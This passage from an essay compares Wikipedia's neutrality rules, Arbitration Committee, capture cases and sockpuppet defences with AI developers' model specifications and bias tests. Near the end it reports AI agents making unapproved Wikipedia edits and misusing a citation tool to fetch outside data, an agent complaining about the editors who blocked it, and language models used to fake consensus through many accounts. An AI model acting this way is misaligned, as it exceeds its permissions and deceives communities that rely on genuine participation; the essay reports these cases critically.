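Developers' model specifications serve some of the same purposes as Wikipedia's content policies. In the 2025 versions of OpenAI's Model Spec, the section on contested subjects closely resembles Wikipedia's neutrality policy. Under that section, the model should describe significant views fairly, especially those that reliable sources support, and give each one attention in proportion to its support. It should avoid false balance where the evidence favours one side, and it should not normally volunteer its own opinions or steer users towards a political goal.

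Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which the company rewrote in January 2026, compares Claude's role to that of a judge, a mediator or a civil servant. By default, Claude should give balanced information on contested political questions, use neutral terms and keep its opinions to itself. If a user asks for its view on a divisive issue, it may acknowledge having one but decline to share it. This reticence applies mainly where informed people disagree because of differing values or ambiguous evidence, as they do on the ethics of abortion. Where the evidence is clear, Claude should say so plainly, even if the answer is unwelcome.

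Both companies, like Wikipedia's editors, must therefore decide when an answer is clear enough to state as fact. Sanger's 2002 wording would rarely allow this, but the current neutrality policy, the Model Spec and the constitution all do. Wikipedia's editors can consult the source ratings and years of archived discussions. Neither company's document contains a comparable list of rated sources, so outsiders have little to cite if they want to dispute how the model weighed two studies or two newspapers.

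The larger difference is that Wikipedia's editors argue over their policies in public, while OpenAI and Anthropic decide on changes themselves. Both companies have published their documents for anyone to copy, and OpenAI has also published earlier versions, so people can see which sentences changed, but usually not who objected to the old wording, what arguments the staff considered or why one of them prevailed.

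### Asking the public

Developers have sometimes tried to involve the public in writing these rules. The best-known early attempt was *Collective Constitutional AI*, which Anthropic ran in 2023 with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. About 1,000 Americans, chosen to be broadly representative of the adult population, used the online platform Polis to vote on rules for a chatbot and propose their own. They contributed 1,127 statements and cast 38,252 votes.

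Polis sorted the voters into two groups with different voting patterns. The researchers favoured statements that both groups supported, much as bridging-based ranking does on X, rather than simply taking the most popular ones. The resulting constitution overlapped with Anthropic's own by about half, but put more emphasis on objectivity, impartiality and accessibility.

The team then trained one small model on the public's rules and another on Anthropic's. The two were about equally capable and helpful, and had similar political leanings. The public's model showed less social bias on a standard test covering nine categories, such as age and disability. Anthropic kept the public's model as a research project, but in 2024 it added one of the public's principles, on disability rights, to Claude 3's constitution.

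OpenAI tried a different method in 2025. More than 1,000 people from several countries ranked possible answers to requests that involved value judgements and explained their choices. The company compared their preferences with what the Model Spec would recommend and turned the disagreements into proposed amendments. It adopted some, postponed others and rejected the rest. One rejected proposal would have let the model produce political content tailored to particular audiences, which OpenAI considered too risky.

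This exercise had a more direct effect than Anthropic's because it changed the rules for OpenAI's actual products. OpenAI also published much of the data and explained its decisions, but it chose the questions, interpreted the answers and had the final say. When Anthropic rewrote its constitution in 2026, it consulted outside experts and earlier versions of Claude, and again kept the decision for itself. All three exercises were consultation without control, which Elmqvist and colleagues criticise.

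A survey is also a poor substitute for a talk page. Participants in the Polis exercise could vote on each other's statements but couldn't reply to them, so nobody had to answer a good objection. They took part only once, while a Wikipedia editor can return when a rule produces a bad result and use that case to argue for changing the rule.

### Testing whether models are even-handed

A good rule helps little if the model applies it badly. In *Seeing Like an AI* (2024), Ashkinaze and colleagues gave language models Wikipedia's neutrality policy and asked them to identify edits that broke it. The models were right 64% of the time, compared with 50% for guessing. Some flagged bias too often and others too rarely.

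The models did better at rewriting biased sentences. They removed 79% of the words that Wikipedia's editors had removed, but they also made many changes the editors had not thought necessary. Members of the public still tended to rate the models' versions as more neutral than the editors'. This makes it harder to judge neutrality by asking readers, because a sentence can sound fairer without following the policy more closely.

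The models in that study are now old, and newer ones are probably much better at the task. But some of the difficulty may remain, because the written policy doesn't contain everything editors know about applying it. Zhou, Cho and Terveen (2025), in *LLMs in Wikipedia*, interviewed 16 editors who had used language models for their edits. Experienced editors had the tacit knowledge needed to make the output meet the community's standards, but newcomers often lacked it.

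Later tests have focused on whether models favour one side in politics. *Measuring Perceived Slant in Large Language Models Through User Evaluations* (Westwood, Grimmer and Hall, 2025) reports a study in which about 10,000 Americans judged answers from 24 models to 30 political questions. On most of the questions, both Republicans and Democrats thought nearly all the models leaned left. When the researchers told the models to be neutral, people saw less slant and preferred the answers. This suggests developers can reduce the appearance of bias fairly easily, but it doesn't show that the new answers were more accurate.

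The companies have also tested their own models for political bias. In October 2025, OpenAI used about 500 questions on 100 topics, some neutrally worded and others politically charged, to look for faults such as expressing a political opinion, covering only one side or dismissing the user's view. Its GPT-5 models showed about 30% less bias than their predecessors. They showed the most bias on emotionally charged questions, especially those from a liberal perspective.

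Anthropic published a test the following month using 1,350 pairs of requests. One request in a pair might ask for an essay defending a Democratic policy, and the other for one defending the Republican alternative. Another model judged whether the two answers were equally thorough and helpful. Claude Opus 4.1 treated both sides evenly in 95% of pairs and Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 94%, compared with 97% for Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro, 96% for Grok 4, 89% for GPT-5 and 66% for Meta's Llama 4. Anthropic released the questions and the method so others could repeat the test, which is important because Anthropic designed it, used one of its own models as the main judge and ranked its competitors.

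Equal treatment also differs from due weight. A model that wrote equally persuasive essays for and against homeopathy would do well on a paired test, and that might be the right response to a request for two essays. But if it gave the two positions equal space in an encyclopedia article, it would break Wikipedia's neutrality policy. To test for due weight, people would have to agree on the reliable sources for each question and estimate how much support each view has among them. Wikipedia's editors already do this, one disputed sentence at a time, and their archived discussions would be a reasonable place to find test questions.

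## Arbitration of conduct

An editor who knows Wikipedia's rules on neutrality and sources well can still misquote a book, insult everyone who objects and revert their corrections. Discussion seldom stops such an editor, and an administrator's block may last only a day. Jimmy Wales created the Arbitration Committee in December 2003 to handle cases that discussion and administrators had failed to resolve.

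### Why arbitrators leave the text alone

Editors elect the fifteen arbitrators by secret ballot, replacing part of the committee each December. A candidate needs at least as many votes in favour as against. Terms last between one and three years (Grisel 2023, *Canceling Disputes*). Arbitrators are unpaid volunteers, and editors do not elect them for their knowledge of subjects such as medicine or the Middle East.

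Wikipedia's arbitrators have several good reasons not to rule on content. If they did, they would become its first editor-in-chief, and their elections would turn into contests over the disputed articles. A binding ruling on a sentence could also keep it in place after better sources had appeared. The committee's fifteen members, who have no special knowledge of the subject, can judge conduct more easily because the edit history shows whether an editor reverted five times in a day or called an opponent a liar.

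Disputes over sources are harder to classify as either conduct or content. The committee treats misrepresenting a source as misconduct, but arbitrators have to compare the disputed sentence with the source to establish it, and this comes close to judging content. Stopping short of judging content can also draw criticism. After a 2023 ruling on articles about the Holocaust in Poland, the historian Shira Klein objected that the committee had not confronted the falsification of history, according to Chapman University's *Ruling on Wikipedia's Distortion of Holocaust History Lacks Depth*.

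Conduct rulings change the content of articles even when the arbitrators do not address it. An average RfC draws so few people that banning three regular participants from a subject could reverse the result of the next one. Steinsson's account of the homeopathy article depends partly on this effect, since early rulings removed more editors from one camp than from the other.

### Stricter rules for contentious topics

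Some subjects produce so much misconduct that the committee cannot hear every complaint itself. It designates these as contentious topics, where a single administrator can restrict an editor or a page without the community's prior agreement. For example, the administrator might ban someone from the subject or limit how often people may revert an article. Editors must normally have received a notice about the special rules before an administrator can sanction them personally.

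The Israeli–Palestinian conflict is among the most tightly regulated of these subjects, and two further rules apply throughout it. One limits each editor to a single revert on a page in 24 hours. Suppose an editor adds a disputed sentence to an article about the Gaza war at 9:00, and a second editor removes it at 10:00. If the first restores it at 11:00, the second cannot remove it again until after 10:00 the next day, and so has a strong reason to use the talk page. But a third editor who agrees with the second can remove the sentence at noon, so the limit still favours the side with more people.

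The other rule bars anyone whose account is less than 30 days old or has made fewer than 500 edits from editing these articles. A newcomer who finds a wrong date can only request a correction on the talk page. The rule slows down banned editors who return under a new name and people who recruit sympathisers for a quick vote. It also shuts out a historian who has just opened an account, and a determined group can get around it by making hundreds of trivial edits elsewhere. In December 2024, the committee accused editors it was sanctioning of encouraging others to do this.

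Editors report breaches at a noticeboard called arbitration enforcement. The person complaining lists the edits at issue, the accused editor replies, and administrators discuss what to do in a separate section. In 2024 this system had difficulty handling disputes over Palestine and Israel.

### From complaint to ruling

Most cases begin when one editor files a request naming the people involved and showing that earlier attempts to settle the dispute have failed. Other editors comment, and the arbitrators vote in public on whether to hear the case. They accept it if votes in favour outnumber votes against by at least four, or if an absolute majority of active arbitrators vote to hear it. They can instead send the matter back to the community, as they did with Jerusalem.

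In August 2024, administrators handling a complaint at arbitration enforcement referred it to the Arbitration Committee, and another referral followed. These led to the Palestine–Israel case, the fifth on the subject since 2008. *Analyzing commonalities of some contentious topics* (Barkeep49, 2025), written by a former arbitrator, looks for what had gone wrong. It examines the 173 enforcement requests that administrators closed between January 1 and December 16, 2024. Of these, 81 concerned Palestine and Israel, and 18 concerned gender, the next largest subject.

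Barkeep49 found that the referred complaints all involved more than two editors. Administrators could judge whether one person had broken a rule, but they struggled to agree when several people had been provoking and supporting each other for months. The hardest complaints did not stay open longest or attract an unusual number of administrators, although Barkeep49 had expected one or the other. Requests about the conflict took six days on average, about the same as the rest. This analysis was one person's reading of a single year's complaints, but the finding about multiple editors fits the design of the noticeboard, where each request normally concerns one editor.

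Once the committee accepts a case, it opens an evidence page, where anyone may submit links to particular edits within a word limit. In the Palestine–Israel case, the deadline for evidence was December 14, 2024. Bri (2024), in *Palestine-Israel articles 5*, describes three of the submissions:

- An analysis of 12 long discussions on the talk page of the article on Zionism found debates lasting months, the same few people in most of them, and many secondary accounts.
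- A study of proposals to rename articles found that editors tended to vote according to their side in the conflict.
- A review of the article on genocide of indigenous peoples found edit warring and repeated RfCs that wore down the opposition.

The committee also considered a related case in private, because the evidence concerned coordination outside Wikipedia and could have exposed people's identities. It banned at least one editor in that case.

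After the evidence stage, the parties and other editors use a workshop page to suggest what the ruling should contain. The workshop closed a week after the evidence deadline. Workshops are often chaotic. One arbitrator whom Grisel quotes compared the experience to "having a philosophical discussion in a middle of a riot".

One or more arbitrators then draft a proposed decision, which contains principles that restate the relevant rules, findings of fact that set out what each person did, and remedies that impose sanctions. The committee votes on each item separately, so it can agree that somebody edit warred and still reject the proposed sanction. *Palestine-Israel articles 5 has closed* (Bri, 2025) reports an 8–6 vote against banning one editor from the whole site. A majority then chose a suspended ban, which the committee could activate later by a simple motion without hearing a new case.

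### The 2025 sanctions

The committee found that editors had repeatedly overridden each other's changes, closed debates unilaterally to secure a result, insulted people and misrepresented sources. It banned eight of them from the subject in January 2025. The Times of Israel's *Edit wars over Israel spur rare ban of 8 Wikipedia editors* describes six as pro-Palestinian and two as pro-Israel. The bans are indefinite, but the editors could appeal after 12 months, according to Pirate Wires, an online publication that had campaigned against several of them.

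The committee also gave administrators a new sanction, the balanced editing restriction. An editor under it may make no more than a third of their edits in any 30-day period to pages about the conflict. The count covers articles, drafts and the talk pages of both. An editor who wants to make 120 edits about the conflict must therefore make at least 240 to other pages of these types.

An administrator can impose this restriction on an editor who has broken no conduct rule but concentrates too heavily on the subject. This moves the committee some way from judging behaviour. The reasoning is understandable, since people who edit only one conflict often have a cause to promote and can outlast other editors. But a scholar of the region might concentrate on it for better reasons. The restriction is also easy to evade, because rewriting an entire section about Gaza can count as one edit, the same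 as fixing a comma in an unrelated article.

Pro-Israel critics disagreed about the ruling. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL) welcomed it and pointed out that several of the banned editors had taken part in the discussions that downgraded the ADL as a source. The author of Wikipedia Flood, a blog that accuses the encyclopedia of antisemitism, said the case showed that the committee could not control organised propagandists. *Pirate Wires* credited its October 2024 investigation with prompting the case, although administrators had made the first referral two months earlier. The publicity may still have added to the pressure on arbitrators.

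Editors sympathetic to the Palestinians received three-quarters of the bans. That ratio doesn't show bias by itself, because their side may have had more active editors or committed more of the misconduct. Testing for bias would require applying the same standard to everyone who edits these pages, including people nobody reported. Each side accuses the other of breaking the rules to promote its view, and both have an incentive to report opponents and overlook allies.

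Enforcement has continued since the case closed. JNS's *Wikipedia bans anti-Israel editor from editing articles on Israeli-Palestinian conflict* reported that in 2026 administrators banned an editor from the subject who had made more than 54,000 edits. An editor banned by administrators can ask them to reconsider or appeal to the committee. Editors whom the committee itself banned must ask it to amend its ruling.

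The pro-Israel campaign has shifted its focus from the banned editors to their remaining edits. Shlomit Lir, a researcher at the University of Haifa, told JNS that many of the biased edits and selective references stay in the articles after a ban. According to the ADL's *Damage Done* (October 2026), nobody has reviewed the banned editors' work. The Yeshiva World's *WIKIPEDIA BIAS* cites the ADL's figure that 91% of one permanently banned editor's changes were still in place.

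Lir and the ADL are right that a ban does not repair an article. However, the 91% survival rate is weak evidence of bias, because most of any prolific editor's work is routine, and other people may have read the disputed passages and accepted them. A comparison with the rate for editors who were never banned would be more informative. Because the committee cannot rule on content, it also cannot order a clean-up of the text. Someone has to go through the articles and argue for each change, and few people now want to work on the subject.

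### Do well-connected editors get off lightly?

Grisel argues that the committee considers how powerful the parties are as well as what they did. He reviewed all 524 cases it decided between February 2004 and July 2020, and ranked the remedies by severity. He estimated each party's standing by counting their edits to the pages where Wikipedians discuss policies and governance. The median party had made 1,170 of these edits, plus 218 on the accompanying talk pages. Among editors who received penalties ranging from admonishments to site bans, those with harsher penalties tended to have lower counts.

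Warnings did not fit the pattern because they are the mildest penalty but went to people with low counts. Grisel attributes this to established editors already knowing the rules and so seldom needing a warning. He also set aside administrators who had lost their powers, whose median was 2,738, because only prominent editors can become administrators.

Grisel acknowledges that the pattern could have an innocent cause, since people who spend years discussing the rules may commit less serious offences. He therefore interviewed 28 people, including arbitrators, editors who had been parties to cases and others who had commented on them. One arbitrator said the committee gives longtime contributors more leeway. A former member said that if enough people push for something, "it is very hard for the Arbitration Committee to go the other way."

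Editors lobby the committee partly in public. Thirty made opening statements in a case about drug prices, and in another case, eighteen otherwise uninvolved people wrote for or against an editor called Magioladitis. Several praised his years of service, which had little bearing on whether he had misused a bot. Experienced editors also told Grisel that they coordinate off the site, where nobody can catch them breaking the rule against canvassing. He concludes that the committee would rather end a dispute than work out who was right, and that punishing one isolated person upsets fewer people than punishing ten who have allies.

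The interviews make this plausible, but they cannot show how often it happens, and some of the people interviewed had lost their cases. If the edit counts include edits made after a case, banned editors will also have lower totals simply because they had to stop editing. Grisel also found that the committee readily removes administrators' powers but usually lets them keep editing.

Earlier research is more favourable. In 2009, the law professors David Hoffman and Salil Mehra analysed more than 250 of the committee's decisions, recording the misconduct it found and the remedies it imposed. The arbitrators generally ignored the content of disputes, and similar findings led to similar remedies. Hoffman and Mehra saw the system as a way to remove troublesome editors while keeping those who might still be useful.

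The consistency between remedies and findings does not rule out favouritism, because the analysis started from the committee's own findings. If two editors insulted people equally often but the arbitrators recorded a finding against only the one without friends, the remedies would still match the findings. To detect the unfairness, someone would have to read the original edits and judge how bad they were without knowing who had made them.

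In a 2017 study of how the committee reaches its decisions, the sociologist Piotr Konieczny found that nationality, activity, experience and a wish to avoid conflict had little effect, while lack of time mattered much more than it does in ordinary courts. These findings don't necessarily contradict Grisel's conclusion, since none of those factors is the same as a party's ability to bring thirty supporters. Lack of time could even make the supporters more effective, if busy volunteers rely on the statements in front of them instead of checking every edit.

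Standing may also affect which cases the committee hears. *Conflict and Control* draws on 1,483 cases proposed between 2004 and 2023 and measures editors' standing by their role, time on Wikipedia and number of edits. The filer's standing was associated with whether the committee accepted the case, and the people taking part in its deliberations were far more experienced than the average editor.

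These findings are initial, and the association may exist because veterans file better requests, since they know which complaints the committee takes and have usually tried the earlier steps. But Grisel's 524 decided cases cover most of the same period, which suggests that the committee turned away well over half of the requests. Access matters more when it is this scarce, and a newcomer whose request fails has no higher body to appeal to.

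### Meta's Oversight Board

The closest thing to this committee at a large technology company is the Oversight Board, which began hearing cases about Facebook and Instagram in 2020. Meta, which owns both, chose the board's first four co-chairs and then chose the other original members with them. The board now picks its own new members, and the trustees of a fund that Meta set up to pay for the board formally appoint them. Users do not vote on members. The trustees cannot remove a member for deciding a case against Meta, which gives the board some independence.

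Unlike Wikipedia's arbitrators, Meta's Oversight Board rules on content. Users who have exhausted Meta's own appeals can ask the board to restore a post or take one down, and Meta can refer cases too. Under the board's charter, Meta must carry out the decision unless doing so could break the law. Meta also undertakes to apply the decision to identical posts in the same context where technically feasible. The board can also make recommendations about Meta's general rules, which Meta must answer publicly but may reject.

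The decision on Donald Trump in May 2021 shows the limits of the Oversight Board's power. The board agreed that Facebook had been right to suspend him after the attack on the US Capitol, but objected that the company's rules did not provide for an indefinite suspension. It gave Facebook six months to choose a proper penalty, and Facebook chose a two-year suspension. In January 2025, Meta ended its fact-checking programme in the United States and loosened its rules on hateful speech, and the board could only criticise the changes afterwards as hasty.

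The board has binding power over a small number of posts and very little over the policies that affect all the others. Wikipedia's arbitrators cannot decide how an article is worded, but they can impose a one-revert limit on everyone who edits a subject, and the editors bound by these rules elect them. The board's decisions are easier for the losing side to understand because it explains why a particular post should stay or go, but its legitimacy still depends on a company's promise to obey it.

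No major AI developer appears to have made even that promise about what its models write. Anthropic has a Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose members hold no shares in the company and can choose some of its directors. The trust gives outsiders influence over who runs Anthropic, but not the power to correct an answer. OpenAI has a safety committee that can hold back a new model, but its members come from OpenAI's board. Courts and regulators can sometimes force a developer to change its product, but a reader who thinks an answer about Jerusalem is slanted will rarely have a legal claim.

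Meta's arrangement shows that a company can give outsiders the final decision on individual pieces of text and stay in business. The board's procedure was designed for posts that stay in one place and that people can identify, so a developer copying it would first have to decide which answers people could appeal. Wikipedia's procedure would be harder to copy because its sanctions rely on people's desire to keep editing, which a model doesn't have.

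## Capture, exclusion and manufactured consensus

Capture occurs when a small group takes over a self-governing community's rules and offices and uses them to exclude opponents. The best-known case is the Croatian Wikipedia, which a small group of administrators who promoted far-right views controlled from at least 2011 to 2020. For years, a blocked editor there could appeal only to friends of the administrator who had imposed the block. On the English Wikipedia, an editor who is unfairly blocked can appeal to other administrators and, in some cases, to the Arbitration Committee.

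### How the Croatian Wikipedia was lost

Most of what outsiders know about how insiders experienced the takeover of the Croatian Wikipedia comes from *Governance Capture in a Self-Governing Community* (Kharazian, Starbird and Hill, 2024), which draws on interviews with 15 people, including editors of the Croatian and Serbian editions. The Croatian edition opened in 2003. Its founders became much less active between 2005 and 2007, and a second generation of administrators replaced them. For a time, one of these new administrators was practically the only active bureaucrat, a role with the power to appoint and remove administrators. After that, editors could rise only through personal ties to the people already in charge.

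A second leader coordinated allies in private chats on Discord and Telegram. According to a steward, one of the volunteers elected to handle problems across all editions, this leader installed friendly administrators and two checkusers. Checkusers can see technical data about accounts, such as their internet addresses, which helps them catch people who run several accounts. The steward said one of the two later fabricated such data to clear the leader during an investigation. The group also used duplicate accounts to rig administrator elections.

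The Croatian edition had no written policy on blocking, so administrators could block almost anyone. One administrator cited a rule against hate speech to block an editor who had pointed out the edition's far-right bias. Another editor's additions on LGBT subjects were repeatedly removed, supposedly for faults in language or style. An interviewee compared the administrators to "medieval lords". Many editors stopped contributing.

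The Croatian Wikipedia's article on Jasenovac shows how capture affected its content. Jasenovac was a concentration camp run by the Ustasha, the fascist movement that ruled Croatia as a Nazi puppet state and murdered hundreds of thousands of Serbs, Jews, Roma and dissidents. The English, German, French and Spanish editions called it a concentration and extermination camp. Between 2017 and 2020, the Croatian edition called it a "collection and labor camp". It also gave equal weight to historians' estimates of the number of victims and to much lower figures from people known for denying the crimes. A reader unfamiliar with the subject might have thought the article neutral because it reported both sides.

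Editors began complaining about Croatian Wikipedia's administrators around 2007, and newspapers took up the story in 2010. In 2013, Croatia's education minister told students to avoid the site, and editors opened a request for comment on Meta-Wiki, where volunteers from all the language editions discuss common problems, but the administrators stayed in office. Undark's *Wikipedia has a language problem. Here's how to fix it* (2021) criticises the Wikimedia Foundation, the non-profit that runs Wikipedia, for not acting until 2020.

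The takeover ended mainly because volunteers persisted. In November 2020, another RfC banned the group's leading administrator, Kubura, from every Wikimedia project. *Croatian Wikipedia* (Smallbones, 2021) quotes a participant who said Kubura had "an army of socks" (duplicate accounts), and investigators linked about eighty to him. Other members of the group had lost their powers by March 2021.

The Foundation then published an assessment by an anonymous outside expert, who blamed the decision to run separate Croatian, Serbian and Bosnian editions alongside the original Serbo-Croatian one, although speakers can understand all four. Editors had sorted themselves among the editions by politics, and the Croatian edition lost the disagreement that normally keeps editors honest. The expert suggested choosing administrators jointly with the neighbouring editions, or even merging the editions again,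 and warned that the banned administrators might return under new names. Jan Eissfeldt, the Foundation's head of trust and safety, admitted to Smallbones that the Foundation "did not adequately understand some of the unique risks".

### Why the Serbian edition held out longer

Separate editions can't be the whole explanation, because the Serbian edition was separate too. Kharazian and colleagues think the Croatian and Serbian editions were both attractive targets because each had a large audience and many readers who cared about national history. The Bosnian edition had far fewer readers, and the Serbo-Croatian one attracted people who were tired of nationalism. The Croatian and Serbian editions differed more in how people gained power and what limited that power.

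| | Croatian edition | Serbian edition |
|---|---|---|
| Devices reading it each month | About 4 million | About 4 million |
| Active editors each month | 181 | 318 |
| Becoming an administrator | Through ties to the ruling group | In the early years, by editing for a month |
| Removing an administrator | No procedure on the rules page in June 2021 | A vote under written rules |
| Blocking policy | Still a proposal in October 2022 | Detailed |

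A founder of the Serbian edition also made anyone who stayed for two months a bureaucrat, which spread power among people who disagreed. One editor described the split between liberals and right-wingers as about "50-50", which Kharazian and colleagues connect with Shi and colleagues' finding that politically mixed groups write better articles. The Serbian edition combined this openness with rules. For example, voting in an administrator election required an account that was at least three months old and had some recent edits, so nobody could create new accounts just before an election to gain extra votes. A local non-profit, Wikimedia Serbia, also brought outside attention, although it did not control the articles.

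Kharazian and colleagues conclude that a Wikipedia edition is most at risk when it is worth capturing, promotes people through personal connections and relies on informal custom to restrain them. Their explanation is plausible, but two editions are too few to separate the effects of openness, rules and size. The takeover may also explain why some rules were missing, since administrators who abused their powers had little reason to write a procedure for removing themselves. The interviews were in English, mostly with people who saw capture as a threat. Two former Croatian administrators said to have played key roles did not reply.

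The Serbian edition now looks like a less reassuring comparison. Bluerasberry, Bri and Oltrepier (2026) report in *Six Serbian Wikipedia editors banned following controversy about political bias* that the Foundation banned at least six of the edition's administrators and most active editors from all Wikimedia projects on March 30, 2026. Three other administrators then gave up their powers. Serbian magazines had accused the edition of nationalist bias about the Yugoslav wars and of favouring the government in its coverage of anti-corruption protests.

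It is unclear whether this was a second capture. An experienced Serbian editor told Bluerasberry and colleagues that the six did not seem to be a coordinated group and included both supporters and opponents of the government. The Foundation gave no public reasons. The edition's early openness had not kept the number of administrators high. In April 2026 it had 10 active administrators for about 704,000 articles.

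### Polite distortion and the Holocaust in Poland

The English edition has far more editors and a working Arbitration Committee, so a few administrators could not take it over in the same way. A small group might still dominate one subject. In *Wikipedia's Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust*, the historians Grabowski and Klein (2023) accused a group of committed editors of spending a decade promoting a version of events favoured by right-wing Polish nationalists. They said that articles played down Polish antisemitism, exaggerated how much Poles had done to save Jews and insinuated that most Jews had supported Communism. Nathan TeBlunthuis accepted their main finding in his review of the essay for a research newsletter (TeBlunthuis, Konieczny and Bayer, 2023).

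Piotr Konieczny, the newsletter's second author and the sociologist who studied how the Arbitration Committee reaches its decisions, was among the accused. He edits Wikipedia as Piotrus. He and the editors Volunteer Marek and Richard Tylman each published a reply, and PRCHiZ's *Wikipedia’s Intentional Distortion of the History of the Holocaust* (2023) lists all three. Konieczny and Volunteer Marek denied distorting history. They objected that the essay took edits out of context and relied too heavily on the account of Icewhiz, an opponent whom the Foundation had banned.

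The Arbitration Committee opened a case on its own initiative in March 2023 and ruled in May. It found misconduct by several editors and banned some of them from the subject. It did not decide whether the articles were accurate or whether Grabowski and Klein had described the history correctly, and Klein objected to this.

A process that judges conduct has trouble with an editor who distorts an article politely. Suppose a manager at a town's cement works edits the article on the town for two years, never reverting twice in a day and thanking everyone for their comments. One month they shorten the summary of a critical health study, citing due weight. The next, they add a local historian's praise for the company. They answer each objection at length, with references to policy, until the other editors give up. By the end the article favours the company, but no single edit would justify a ban,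 and it would be much easier to punish an exasperated opponent for calling the manager a liar.

Arbitrators can check whether an editor misrepresented a source, but they would have to know the scholarship to prove that someone chose weak sources on purpose or left out strong ones. In 2019 they tried to avoid this problem by requiring academic-quality sources for articles on Poland's wartime history. The rule keeps out nationalist blogs, but a determined editor can still quote selectively from good books.

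### Entrenched leaders and missing editors

Leaders can become entrenched without planning to take over. *Laboratories of Oligarchy?* (Shaw and Hill, 2014) tested the sociologist Robert Michels's "iron law of oligarchy", the theory that as an organisation grows, a few early members come to monopolise power and their interests drift away from everyone else's. The study used complete records from 683 wikis that had become large and complex, and its results supported Michels. As the wikis grew, they became less likely to appoint new administrators, and the existing ones reverted more work by experienced contributors.

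These wikis belonged to the hosting company Wikia and covered subjects such as games and television, so their leaders had less reason than Wikipedia's to push a political line. Entrenchment also differs from capture, because long-serving administrators may be fair, but it leaves fewer people who could stop them if they weren't. Even the English Wikipedia had only 411 active administrators in April 2026, a record low according to Bluerasberry and colleagues.

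Wikipedia's editors also differ demographically from its readers. In 2013, Hill and Shaw adjusted an earlier survey for differences in who had responded, and estimated that women made up about 16% of editors worldwide and 23% of adult editors in the United States. Later Wikimedia Foundation surveys also found that women were a small minority, and that fewer than 1% of American editors identified as Black. An editor of the Croatian edition told Kharazian and colleagues that women and LGBT people were underrepresented there, partly because nobody was working to recruit them.

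Wikipedia's rules reduce the harm somewhat, because editors are supposed to weigh published sources rather than their own experience. But someone still has to notice a missing source or a slanted phrase, and early reverts drive away newcomers who might. Undark argues that the crowd has to be large, diverse and independent for its corrections to work. The crowd is not independent when one person controls many of the accounts.

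### Buying a majority

One person can use duplicate accounts to make their opinion look like a consensus. They can split reverts between the accounts so that none breaks the three-revert rule, have the accounts support each other in an RfC, or use them to vote for a friend in an administrator election. In *Sockpuppets rewrote Wikipedia to present Democratic candidates as socialists* (2026), Mantzarlis traced nine such accounts that targeted five closely contested districts in the 2026 US midterm elections. On September 21, one of them rewrote the section on the political positions of Amish Shah, a candidate in Arizona, and deleted a description of him as a "moderate Democrat".

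Editors who suspect that one person is using several accounts can open a public investigation. They look for accounts that edit at the same hours, support each other in discussions or make the same spelling mistakes. A checkuser, an editor with access to technical data such as IP addresses, can then compare the accounts. Neither method is conclusive, since colleagues may share an office connection and a careful manipulator can use several connections.

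Real people who coordinate elsewhere are harder to catch, because each has a separate connection and writing style. Hong Kong Free Press' *Wikipedia bans 7 mainland Chinese power users over infiltration and exploitation* (2021) mentions earlier reports of off-site canvassing to get mainland Chinese administrators elected on the Chinese edition. The Wikimedia Foundation banned seven users after investigating a group of almost 300. It feared "infiltration" of elected bodies and of posts with access to personal information that could put editors in danger.

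Researchers have also looked for slower campaigns on the English edition. *Information Warfare and Wikipedia* (ISD, 2022), by Carl Miller and colleagues, presents a method of searching for signs of Russian state editing. The Signpost (2022) reports that the search found evidence suggesting coordination among 86 accounts, which does not establish who ran them.

AI could make consensus much easier to manufacture. Genetic Literacy Project's *The Russians are coming, the Russians are coming* (2026) reports that a January 2026 paper in *Science* predicted that one person would soon be able to command thousands of social media accounts that write unique posts and adapt without constant supervision. An experiment revealed in 2025 shows that part of this was already possible. Researchers at the University of Zurich had secretly used AI to post more than a thousand comments in a Reddit debating forum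 over several months, some of them written as invented people with their own life stories. The forum's moderators learned of the experiment when the researchers told them.

Wikipedia's defences rely on convincing participation taking effort. Before anyone could automate it, a person running twelve accounts in the RfC on the cement works would probably have written several comments that just said "agree", and a good closer would have given them little weight. A language model can write twelve different comments that all cite policy, and can quickly make the 500 edits that each account needs for the most restricted subjects.

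This would do little against the public health report, because twelve well-written comments add no new source. It would help more in a dispute over due weight, where the number of editors on each side matters more.

There is less evidence of manufactured consensus on Wikipedia itself. In October 2026 the Wikimedia Foundation disclosed that OpenAI's agents, AI models acting on their own over many steps, had made unapproved edits there. Greig (2026, *Wikimedia Foundation*) reports that in some of these edits the agents tried to misuse a citation tool to fetch data from other sites. Agents had also left notes about their tasks in a public notebook that the Foundation hosts, but this "did not appear to turn into coordination". The agents seem to have been using Wikipedia more for its tools than for its articles. Another AI agent, which volunteers blocked in March 2026, filed a complaint about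 the human editors. Neither case involved a fake majority, though a successful one would be hard to detect.

### Public records and slow repairs

In Wikipedia's defence, outsiders uncovered many of these failures from its own records. Grabowski and Klein could examine a decade of edits without anyone's permission, and Kharazian and colleagues could check what the Croatian rules page said on a particular day. In *How to investigate potential sockpuppets and manipulation on Wikipedia* (2026), Mantzarlis recommends the community's public investigations to journalists as a source of leads. Edits remain open to inspection even after the person who made them is globally banned. AI models' answers have no comparable public record.

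A public record helps only if somebody reads it. In late 2024, Wikipedia's article on David Woodard, an obscure American artist, became available in more languages than the article on any country, and it eventually reached 335. Grnrchst (2025) found in *The article in the most languages* that hardly anyone had noticed. Small editions are especially vulnerable because they may have few editors who can judge whether a new biography belongs there. Large editions can miss problems too. *Haaretz* reported in 2019 that for about 15 years the English Wikipedia had described a Nazi extermination camp in Warsaw, with gas chambers that never existed.

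On the Croatian edition, people noticed the problem early but could not get anyone to act. Kubura was banned about thirteen years after the first complaints and seven years after the Meta-Wiki RfC had described the problem to the whole movement. The Foundation's expert assessment attributed this to the lack of any effective way to deal with an edition whose own officials were the problem. The record also lacks private chats and, in the Serbian case, the Foundation's reasons.

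Some distortions do harm long before anyone could be expected to expose them. Mantzarlis published the investigation of the nine accounts on November 25, 2026, about two months after the edit to Shah's page and three weeks after the election.

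## How Wikipedia's editors have governed AI-written text

For most of Wikipedia's history, text that read like an encyclopedia article took real work to write. A language model can now produce such text in seconds, with references, but an editor may need hours to check whether the references support it. Sage Ross works for Wiki Education, a non-profit that runs Wikipedia assignments at universities. He said at a panel in September 2026 that editors used to judge how far to trust strangers partly by how well they wrote, and that AI "really breaks down those signals" (summarised in Wiki Education's *Wikipedia in the age of generative AI*, 2026).

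Wikipedia's essay on large language models describes an informal contract under which editors put effort into their contributions so that others don't have to clean up after them. Since late 2022, editors have tried to uphold that contract through requests for comment (RfCs), administrators' powers and checks against sources, the same methods they use in other disputes.

### Two failures and a run of short rules

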